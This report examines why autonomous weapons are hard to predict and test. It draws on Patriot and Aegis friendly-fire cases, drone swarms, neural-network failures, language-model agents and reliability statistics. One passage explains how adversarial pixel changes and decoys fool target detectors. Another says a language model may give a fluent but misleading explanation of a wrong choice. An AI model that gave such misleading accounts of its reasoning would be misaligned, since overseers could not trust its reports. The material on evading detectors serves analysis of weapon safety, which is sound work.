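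The classification software had followed its criteria, the Mode 4 equipment at the battery had worked, and both crews had followed their rules. The Tornado's IFF was the only part that had clearly failed. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

Commanders responded by having Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before firing. This precaution played a part in the next shootdown. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and later studied the accidents for the Army.

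On 2 April a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the missile should have been and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

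US Central Command's official summary gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. A second battery nearer the front then made it too. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

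The two accounts disagree about what the radars had detected and whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's account explains more, because Central Command did not say how three groups of people could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. In both accounts, connections between systems made things worse. Three matching reports are strong evidence only if they could have been wrong for different reasons. Central Command's account also weakens Scharre's point about human variety, because in that account people in three places made the same mistake.

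The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, looked at both cases. It found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the links and software needed for Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar planes to share and match their data were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these systems already did this. The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and not the war in Iraq.

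The last problem was so serious because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. By the board's figures, the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition flights. Software that recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so an operator who believed every alarm would be wrong 82 per cent of the time. In a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, fewer than one in 200 of the same software's alarms would be false. The difference would come entirely from the operational profile, since the software's error rate would be the same in both wars.

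The actual error rate was far lower than that. With 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there were up to 2.5 million pairings of a battery with a friendly flight, and two ended in a shootdown. The Patriot did very well against missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* counted nine interceptions out of nine, while the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

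Afterwards the Army added satellite radios and improved the software that classifies objects and matches tracks. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of upgraded Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* reported that most accounts of the 2026 incident blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, though anonymous sources blamed a fighter jet. The investigation was still under way.

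### High-reliability organisations

Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose work Hawley draws on, studied what they call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous and complicated operations with very few disasters. The usual examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People there notice small errors, expect surprises and stay wary even when things are going well. If they can keep disasters rare year after year, accidents may depend on the organisation as much as on the technology.

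Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, but he also says that Patriot units fell short of being high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still did in 2017. Their training was too short and relied on rote drills, and operators moved to other jobs before becoming experts. Hawley had described the risks of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

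This counts against using Perrow's theory to excuse the shootdowns. Nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events, but people knew that IFF was unreliable, that the data links were poor and that crews trusted the automatic mode too much. An organisation that had acted on those three facts might well have saved both aircraft.

The US Navy runs two of the standard examples, carriers and submarines, so its Aegis ships are a good place to look for the same habits around an automated weapon. Aegis is the computer system that controls the radars and missiles on the Navy's cruisers and many of its destroyers. Crews must complete set checks before firing, and the Navy expects sailors to challenge a superior's mistake, which it calls "forceful backup". One ship coordinates air defence for the whole group around a carrier. After October 2023, more than 30 Navy warships took part in fighting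 in which the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, tried to attack Navy forces over 200 times.

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was coordinating air defence for its group in the Red Sea, fired at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

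Many of the conditions resembled those in 2003. The ship's data link had been down for about three hours, and its IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. The crew on watch did not know that IFF was down, and observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had also cut back its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble too. The jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

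U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little training together, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention software. Yet TWZ reported that a Navy officer told reporters the fault in how IFF worked with other systems existed "across the board" and not just on cruisers. By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. A more alert crew might have noticed that IFF was failing, but the same fault would have remained on other ships.

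Defenders of the high-reliability view can fairly reply that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its group, so the habits that prevent accidents had little chance to form. But if every accident shows only that the organisation was not reliable enough, no accident can count against the theory. Perrow's followers can likewise explain any long run without accidents as luck. The record of 2003 and 2024 supports the more modest conclusion that good habits probably prevent many accidents but are hard to keep up in a war, when ships and batteries move about, equipment breaks and units that have hardly met must work together.

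### Swarms and enemy software

In a swarm, many robots coordinate by reacting to one another, so a single error can spread. Suppose each of 50 armed drones has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in an hour, and whenever one drone reports a target, all of them attack it. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that the whole swarm attacks by mistake in a given hour is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. If two drones must report the same target before the swarm attacks, the chance falls to at most 9 per cent, and in practice it would be lower because few false alarms would be about the same target. But this protection may disappear when the drones run the same software and look at the same confusing object.

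An army can test its own swarm, but not how that swarm will behave with an enemy's, because the enemy keeps its code secret. For example, suppose a robot fires 1.2 shots for every shot it detects, and its owners test it against a simulated enemy that fires only 0.7. Each exchange multiplies the shooting by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so after ten exchanges it has dropped to about 17 per cent of its original level. The enemy's engineers also build a robot that fires 1.2 shots, test it against a similar simulated opponent and get the same result. When the real robots meet, each exchange multiplies the shooting by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so after ten exchanges it has grown to about 38 times its original level.

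Neither robot's code has a fault, and each side's tests were accurate for the opponent its testers assumed. The escalation comes from the product of two numbers, and each side knows only one of them.

Armies have always had to prepare for enemies whose plans they did not know. Engineers can test a robot against a wide range of imagined opponents, which would have revealed the danger in this example, but they still would not know which opponent it was going to meet. The obvious remedy is to make one's own robot less responsive, but a commander may strongly oppose that when the enemy is really attacking. Scharre also noted that an enemy can learn a predictable machine's rules and trick it into a bad decision, which he called behavioural hacking. Each side therefore has good reason to keep its robots hard for the other to predict.

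In 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to a friendly American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one, fired at it and destroyed the radar. Government Executive reported that the Patriot's crew had left it in automatic mode while they took cover. The sequence wasn't fully automatic, because a human pilot made one of the two decisions, but the battery and the pilot each treated the other's defensive reaction as a threat.

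The best-documented case of competing algorithms comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the government's explanation, as summarised by Scharre, an automated program carried out in 20 minutes a large sale that would normally have taken several hours, other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted, and prices dropped sharply. No firm could have rehearsed this, because competitors do not share their algorithms.

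That explanation is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Independent researchers pointed to a combination of causes. Scharre concluded that the trading programs at least made the crash worse. That is enough to support the comparison with weapons, but it doesn't prove that algorithms can start a crisis by themselves.

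The comparison between markets and war is also limited. After 2010, market regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when a price falls too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. As Scharre pointed out, nobody can call a halt for both sides in a war. Nor can anyone reverse a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade. In other respects, the comparison makes robots look more dangerous than they are. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second, but a robot has to move, aim and reload, and it eventually runs out of ammunition. Fighting between two groups of ground robots would probably escalate over minutes or hours, though with missile defences and drones it could escalate much faster.

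Investigators would also have less evidence after a clash between two armies' robots. Financial exchanges record every order, yet experts were still arguing about the flash crash five years later. Each army would hold only its own records and might have strong reasons not to share them.

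## Why trained neural networks are harder to predict

After the Dhahran failure in 1991, investigators found the faulty calculation in the Patriot's code, and after the 2003 shootdowns, they could read the criteria that led the system to classify a descending Tornado as a missile. They could do this because people had written both the calculation and the criteria. Investigators can't read a trained neural network in the same way, because its rules for labeling an image "tank" are spread over millions of numbers that no person chose.

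### Training by example

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. It receives an image as a list of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. It multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and repeats the process through many layers. A target-recognition network outputs boxes around objects in the image, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1.

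Training sets the weights. People first draw boxes around the tanks and lorries in thousands of images and label each box. The weights start as random numbers, so the network's first answers are useless. After each batch of images, a training program measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and adjusts the weight in that direction. A common measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the score the network gave to the correct label. A score of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a score of 0.99 gives 0.01. After many passes through the images, the network gives high scores to the correct labels.

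At no point does anyone write down what a tank looks like. Developers can specify that the network must find 95 per cent of tanks, but they can't define "tank" in terms of pixels, and if they could they would hardly need the network. The labelled images stand in for a specification. Developers can then check only whether the network agrees with people about further labelled images. (Mathematicians can prove some narrower properties of a network, such as that a slight change in brightness will not alter a particular answer.)

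Training can also produce a network that follows the wrong rule. If every tank in the training images is in a wood and every lorry is on a road, weights that respond to trees reduce the error as well as weights that respond to tracks and turrets. The network will pass any test that uses similar images, and its developers may not know which rule it follows.

### Distribution shift

A network that recognised tanks by the trees around them would fail in a desert. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a learned component was trained on and the data it meets in use. Something similar happened to the Patriot at Dhahran, where the code stayed the same but the operational profile changed. The Patriot's designers had at least stated the speeds and running times they expected, whereas nobody can list all the ways a new scene might differ from a collection of training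 photographs.

The best-known military example comes from a test by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. Its Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Paul Scharre described the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarised his account. A squad of US Marines spent six days walking in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged them to touch the robot undetected.

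All eight Marines avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and another two hid under a cardboard box. Phil Root of DARPA recalled hearing the pair under the box giggle the whole way. Another Marine approached behind a stripped fir tree, which he carried as a disguise. The training data showed people walking, and none of these Marines matched that pattern.

This was a one-day, informal trial of an early system with very little training data, and Scharre said that it did not show what AI could do by 2023. Modern detectors train on far more varied images. The more lasting lesson is that a detector can test well and still be easy to evade. If the engineers had spent the seventh day filming the same Marines on another walk, the detector would probably have done well, and the engineers would not have learned that people could evade it with a cardboard box.

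Armies have little of the data needed to make trained networks more predictable. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer, compares armies with the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, and the company still uses remote staff to help cars out of difficult situations. Armies can't collect comparable footage of a war before it starts. The manager of a US Army project to supply AI said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

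Retraining can also create new problems. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving research, in which vehicles trained on crash data swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can usually work out which other parts of the program depend on it. Retraining, by contrast, may adjust every weight in the network, so the new version may mislabel an image that the old one labelled correctly.

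### Deliberate deception

The Marines also acted much as an enemy would, by looking for the detector's weak points. Unlike a self-driving car, which may meet a strange object by chance, a weapon will meet strange objects that someone has deliberately placed in its way.

In Ukraine, decoys are now used on an industrial scale. Russian forces use cheap inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defence systems, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Brüggmann reported in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) that China was supplying growing numbers of them to lure Ukrainian drones. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) described false air-defence positions with mannequins along roads in occupied territory. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported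 in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) that the mannequins were meant to distract drones with machine vision.

Decoys are much older than neural networks, and they fool human pilots too. But a pilot can use clues other than shape, such as a lack of tracks in the mud or a crew that has not moved since yesterday. A network trained on single photographs of tanks cannot compare today's image with yesterday's, and it can classify an inflatable decoy as a tank because the two look alike.

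Suppose a weapon attacks everything its neural network recognises as a tank, in an area with 100 real tanks and 300 inflatable decoys. If the network classifies 95 per cent of each group as tanks, it will report 380 tanks, of which 285 are decoys, so three in four attacks will be wasted. The network's score on its original test images would still be 95 per cent.

Deception can also exploit how a weapon chooses between objects. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near real ones they have hidden much better. A drone programmed to attack the highest-scoring object would tend to choose the dummy, because a clear view of a good copy can easily score higher than a partial view of the real weapon under a net.

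False radio traffic can work the same way. Maurin (2026) recalls in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call, because Russian forces were listening. A robot that counted radio signals as evidence of a headquarters could be fooled by such a call.

A subtler attack, known for more than a decade, uses the network's own weights to calculate tiny changes to an image that can change the network's answer. It works because small effects add up. Imagine a simple network that multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten each pixel with a positive weight by 1 per cent of the full range and darken the others by the same amount. No person would notice, but the total rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10,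 which may be more than enough to change the network's answer from "lorry" to "tank".

This is harder to do on a battlefield than on a computer. A painted pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, and the attacker needs the network's weights or a similar network to practise on. But armies often lose drones, and an enemy who recovers one intact may recover its network as well. A pattern that worked against one drone would probably work against every drone with the same software, so the enemy could trigger a common-mode failure at will. Steckler notes that China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in algorithms and corrupt an enemy's data.

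### Confident wrong answers

A neural network can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. A robot designed to hold its fire or call an operator when the score is low may therefore do neither when it misidentifies a strange object.

Trained neural networks are harder to predict partly because many classifiers divide 100 per cent among a fixed list of labels. In a hypothetical example, a classifier with the labels "tank", "lorry" and "car" is shown a combine harvester, and its last layer produces raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. These are usually converted to percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. That gives 148, 7.4 and 2.7, or 94 per cent for "tank". The harvester is large, metallic and covered in machinery, so it resembles the tanks in the training images much more than the lorries or cars. The 94 per cent reflects only how well "tank"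 fits compared with the other two labels, not the chance that the object is a tank.

Adding a fourth label, "something else", helps with other kinds of objects that were in the training images. It may not help with a combine harvester if those images didn't include one.

The error measure used in training adds to the problem, because it keeps rewarding higher scores for labels that are already correct. Moving a score from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the error by about nine-tenths. Engineers can partly correct the resulting overconfidence by comparing scores with results on new images and rescaling the scores, so that answers scored at 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. The network is then called well calibrated. But the correction is based on a particular set of images and may stop working after a distribution shift, which is when reliable scores matter most.

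Scharre calls the human side of this problem "mistaking performance for competence". A soldier who has seen a detector correctly identify a hundred tanks will tend to believe it when it labels a harvester as a tank.

### When almost nothing is a target

Even when a detector is well tested and no enemy is trying to fool it, most of its detections can be false. The earlier Patriot example showed this for friendly aircraft and missiles. The share of false detections is usually higher for ground targets, because a camera flying over countryside passes a great many things that are not targets.

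Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects, and one object in 1,000 is a target. Among a million objects:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 950 |
| Other objects | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real. A weapon that fired on every alarm would attack more than ten wrong objects for each right one. A drone with a single warhead that attacked at its first alarm would have a 91 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object.

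If half the objects on a test range were targets, 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. But if engineers calibrated its confidence scores on that range, an alarm marked "99 per cent" would be right only about 9 per cent of the time over the countryside.

If only one object in 1,000 is a target, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,500 for nine in ten alarms to be real. They could instead have the drone attack only after two alarms from the same object. That would also raise the share of real alarms to 90 per cent if the errors on each look were independent, but they are very unlikely to be, because whatever made a harvester look like a tank will still be there a second later. If half the false alarms recur on the second look, at most 16 per cent of the double alarms will be real.

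People can reduce the share of false alarms more by choosing where the detector looks. In an area where one object in ten is a target, 91 per cent of the original detector's alarms are real. A commander who sends a drone to a known tank park excludes most of the objects the detector could mistake for tanks. This helps explain why terminal guidance, in which an operator picks the target and software only follows it, works with cheap hardware.

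### Detection on small onboard computers

The detector in that example is imaginary, and measurements of real ones in military conditions are scarce. Steckler writes that the best object detectors on edge devices (small computers such as those aboard a drone) perform roughly 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. That figure comes from Sapkota and Karkee's *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a survey of a popular family of detectors, not from a field trial.

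The survey compares scores on COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The usual score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detection is correct if the detector's box overlaps the true box by enough, and the score is an average over ten overlap requirements, from loose to very strict, and over all object types. In the version that Steckler cites, the smallest YOLO26 model scored 39.8, and the best larger detector of a different design scored about 56.5. The first score is 30 per cent below the second, which is probably the source of Steckler's figure, although Steckler does not show the calculation.

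The gap is therefore between small and large models on ordinary photographs, and doesn't mean that a drone misses 30 per cent more tanks. A small model may find the tank but score lower because the box it draws is slightly too wide, which matters little to a drone with an explosive charge. But the photographs contain no camouflage nets or smokescreens, so the gap in a war could be much larger.

Steckler also writes that detectors of the type usually found on drones have generally stopped improving on leading benchmarks. That was fair for the smallest models, which scored 39.5 in 2024 and 39.8 in 2025. A later version of Sapkota and Karkee's survey gives 42.3 for the smallest model of the newer YOLO27 and 60.4 for the largest. Both the smallest and largest models have therefore improved, but the smallest still scores 30 per cent lower than the largest.

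Small models are popular on drones because they are fast and need little power. On an ordinary processor, the smallest model of the 2024 detector YOLO11 took about 56 milliseconds per image and scored 39.5, while the medium model took 171 milliseconds and scored 50.3. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 1.1 metres in the shorter time and 3.4 metres in the longer one. Better chips will shrink this difference. The survey's times for YOLO27 are all below 3 milliseconds, but they come from a powerful workstation graphics card that few expendable drones could carry or power.

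Steckler describes how rain, dust, smoke and cloaks that hide body heat make detection harder, but does not measure by how much. The paper's most relevant battlefield figure comes from a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. This is strong evidence that imperfect learned software can be very useful when the alternative is a jammed radio link. However, the figure covers reaching a target, not identifying one, and Steckler adds that the precision of these strikes remains low.

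### Language models as planners

Detecting a tank is easier than deciding whether it has already been destroyed, or whether the men beside it are surrendering. Developers hope that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can make these judgements. Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Either kind of model could take over part of the deliberative layer of a robot's software, turning an order such as "watch the house and report anyone carrying a weapon" into a plan.

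The American military already uses language models in its targeting process. Steckler cites an official's estimate that image recognition had raised the military's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to its Maven software raised it to 5,000. On drones, however, systems that combine images with language-based reasoning remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

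Speed is one obstacle. *General-Purpose Aerial Intelligent Agents Empowered by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a computer built for drones that ran a model with 14 billion weights. The computer drew up to 220 watts and produced five or six tokens (short pieces of words) per second. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take 17 to 20 seconds, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 330 to 400 metres in that time.

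A drone can instead query a model on the ground only when it is stuck. *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) tested this in 400 simulated runs. Software on the drone determined when to query the model and checked each answer before acting on it. Success in hard or ambiguous cases rose from 5 per cent to 95 per cent. However, the method needs a radio link, which an enemy is likely to jam.

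#### Consistency across repeated runs

A planner is hard to predict if the same order produces different results on different days, whatever its average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, repeating every task five times under the same conditions.

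Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures in five attempts give a score of 1, because both are consistent. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Averaged over all the tasks, consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a problem.

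The agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. This weakness is worrying in an army because two officers seldom phrase an order the same way.

The results for confidence were better but mixed. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, but their ability to give higher confidence to their successes than to their failures had improved only on the customer-service tasks, not on the research tasks. That ability matters more for a weapon than calibration does, because an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help an operator decide which attacks to stop.

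Overall, Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in reliability over two years in which the models became much more capable, although recent models broke rules much less often. Newer models have come out since, and none of the tasks involved a robot. The tests also left out deliberate attacks, which probably makes the results look better than they would in a war.

#### Time horizons and the 50 per cent standard

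A better-known measurement seems more encouraging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put this time horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in early 2025.

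The 27-hour figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. The figure therefore does not show that the model can be left alone for 27 hours. The failures are also not spread evenly across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart beforehand could depend on the model for some jobs, but the horizon alone does not show which tasks belong to which group.

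A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 5.4 hours, the same curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about eight minutes. A weapon that chose the wrong target once in a hundred attacks would still be alarming.

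METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because its data cannot support one. METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no marking errors. Even the 80 per cent horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves could double them for recent models and cut the 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent.

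The tasks are also very different from battlefield work, since most involve software and have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. METR reported in a January 2026 note that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' perception was poor. One leading model of late 2025 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, which is closer to a robot's work than writing code is. Models have improved a great deal since then.

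METR expects the length of tasks that language models can complete at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar upward trend. But Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency barely changed while average performance rose, which is a reason for caution.

### Predictability and understandability

A commander who cannot foresee what a network will do might settle for knowing why it did something. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes these as two requirements for an AI system. Predictability requires that the system do what people expect, and understandability requires that it do so for intelligible reasons.

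Testers can know a detector's error rate without knowing the rule it follows, and a machine that follows a simple rule can still be hard to predict. The two escalating robots in the earlier example followed a rule that fits in one sentence, yet neither army could foresee what would happen when they met.

Understanding how a network makes its decisions is most valuable when conditions change. Engineers who know that a network recognises tanks by their tracks and turrets have grounds to expect that its good record in a forest will carry over to a desert. Without that knowledge, they have to start again with new tests.

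Some campaigners want the law to require that weapon systems be understandable. Article 36, a group that works on weapons law, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* that such a rule would prohibit certain kinds of system and make it easier to judge who was responsible for harm. The main objection is that an opaque detector may be more accurate than one whose rule people can follow, so the requirement could lead to more deaths. People can't fully explain how they recognise a face either, but a soldier can answer questions afterwards, and a court can punish her for a reckless judgement.

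Governments would need to decide how much understanding is enough. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which introduced the 2020 study, noted that it was unclear how anyone would measure or enforce such thresholds.

Methods for explaining networks have become common since then, and they are useful mainly before a weapon goes into service. One simple method is to cover a small patch of an image, measure how much the network's score changes, and repeat this across the whole image. This produces a heat map of the areas that most affected the score. If those areas are trees, the tank detector is relying partly on trees, and its developers can collect better images. Ordinary testing on similar photographs would have missed this problem.

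The same map is much less useful for predicting what the network will do with the next image. It shows which pixels mattered but not what rule the network applied to them, so a map centred on the harvester's metal body would look reasonable. It also gives no failure rate. An operator with ten seconds to stop an attack would have little time to study the map, and a plausible one might make a wrong answer more convincing.

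Language models can write out their reasons in plain English, but the explanation is more output from the same network and may leave out whatever determined the answer. A model that picked the wrong house could produce a fluent explanation of why it was the right one.

Even with tools that explain its outputs, a neural network is harder to repair than the Patriot's clock routine. A heat map may show that the network relies on trees in the image, but nobody can delete that rule from millions of weights and be sure that nothing else has changed. The developers have to retrain the network and then retest it on everything it used to get right.

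## What testing can and cannot show

Testers who retest a retrained network, or any other part of an armed robot, have to decide how many tests are enough. A simple formula covers the best case, in which the robot makes no mistakes during its trials.

### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose an army wants to claim that its robot makes a wrongful attack in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. An encounter here is one occasion on which the robot meets a person or vehicle that it could attack. Call the claimed limit p, so that p = 0.0001. If the robot's true failure rate were exactly p, its chance of getting through one encounter without a wrongful attack would be 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n independent encounters would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n to make that chance small, usually 5 per cent, which they call 95 per cent confidence. For a confidence of C, they need (1 − p)ⁿ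 = 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p).

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.0001, n is 29,956 failure-free trials. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p for C = 0.95.

An army could also accept a robot that fails once, but only after a longer test. The chance of no failures or one failure must then be 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

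| Claimed limit | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If they plan 29,956 and extend the test to 47,400 only after seeing a failure, an unreliable robot's chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. A reliable robot can also fail the test. A robot that errs once in 100,000 encounters, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 29,956 trials.

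One wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters is not an especially strict standard. A robot that meets 20 people an hour on a ten-hour patrol has 200 encounters and a 2 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack. An army that sent out a hundred such robots every day should expect about two wrongful attacks a day.

For a robot that watches a street continuously, engineers may prefer to measure failures per hour, λ. The probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, gives the failure-free time needed, T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ, or about 3/λ at 95 per cent confidence. A claim of fewer than one wrongful attack in 10,000 hours therefore needs about 30,000 hours of testing without one. That is 3.4 years for one robot, or twelve and a half days for a hundred robots running the same software.

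### The limits described in 1993

The testing required becomes impossible when the claimed failure rate is very small. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about aircraft controls and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time.

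Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could instead extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove faults. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

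Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.3 years of testing for the same target. An armed robot's decision to fire is somewhat similar, because the robot may face it only a few times a day. But the robot's software processes images many times a second and keeps earlier ones in memory, so a realistic test has to cover the whole encounter.

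Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They imagined an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 100 hours but only a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000. To have a 50 per cent chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

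Repairing faults improves reliability slowly. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less.

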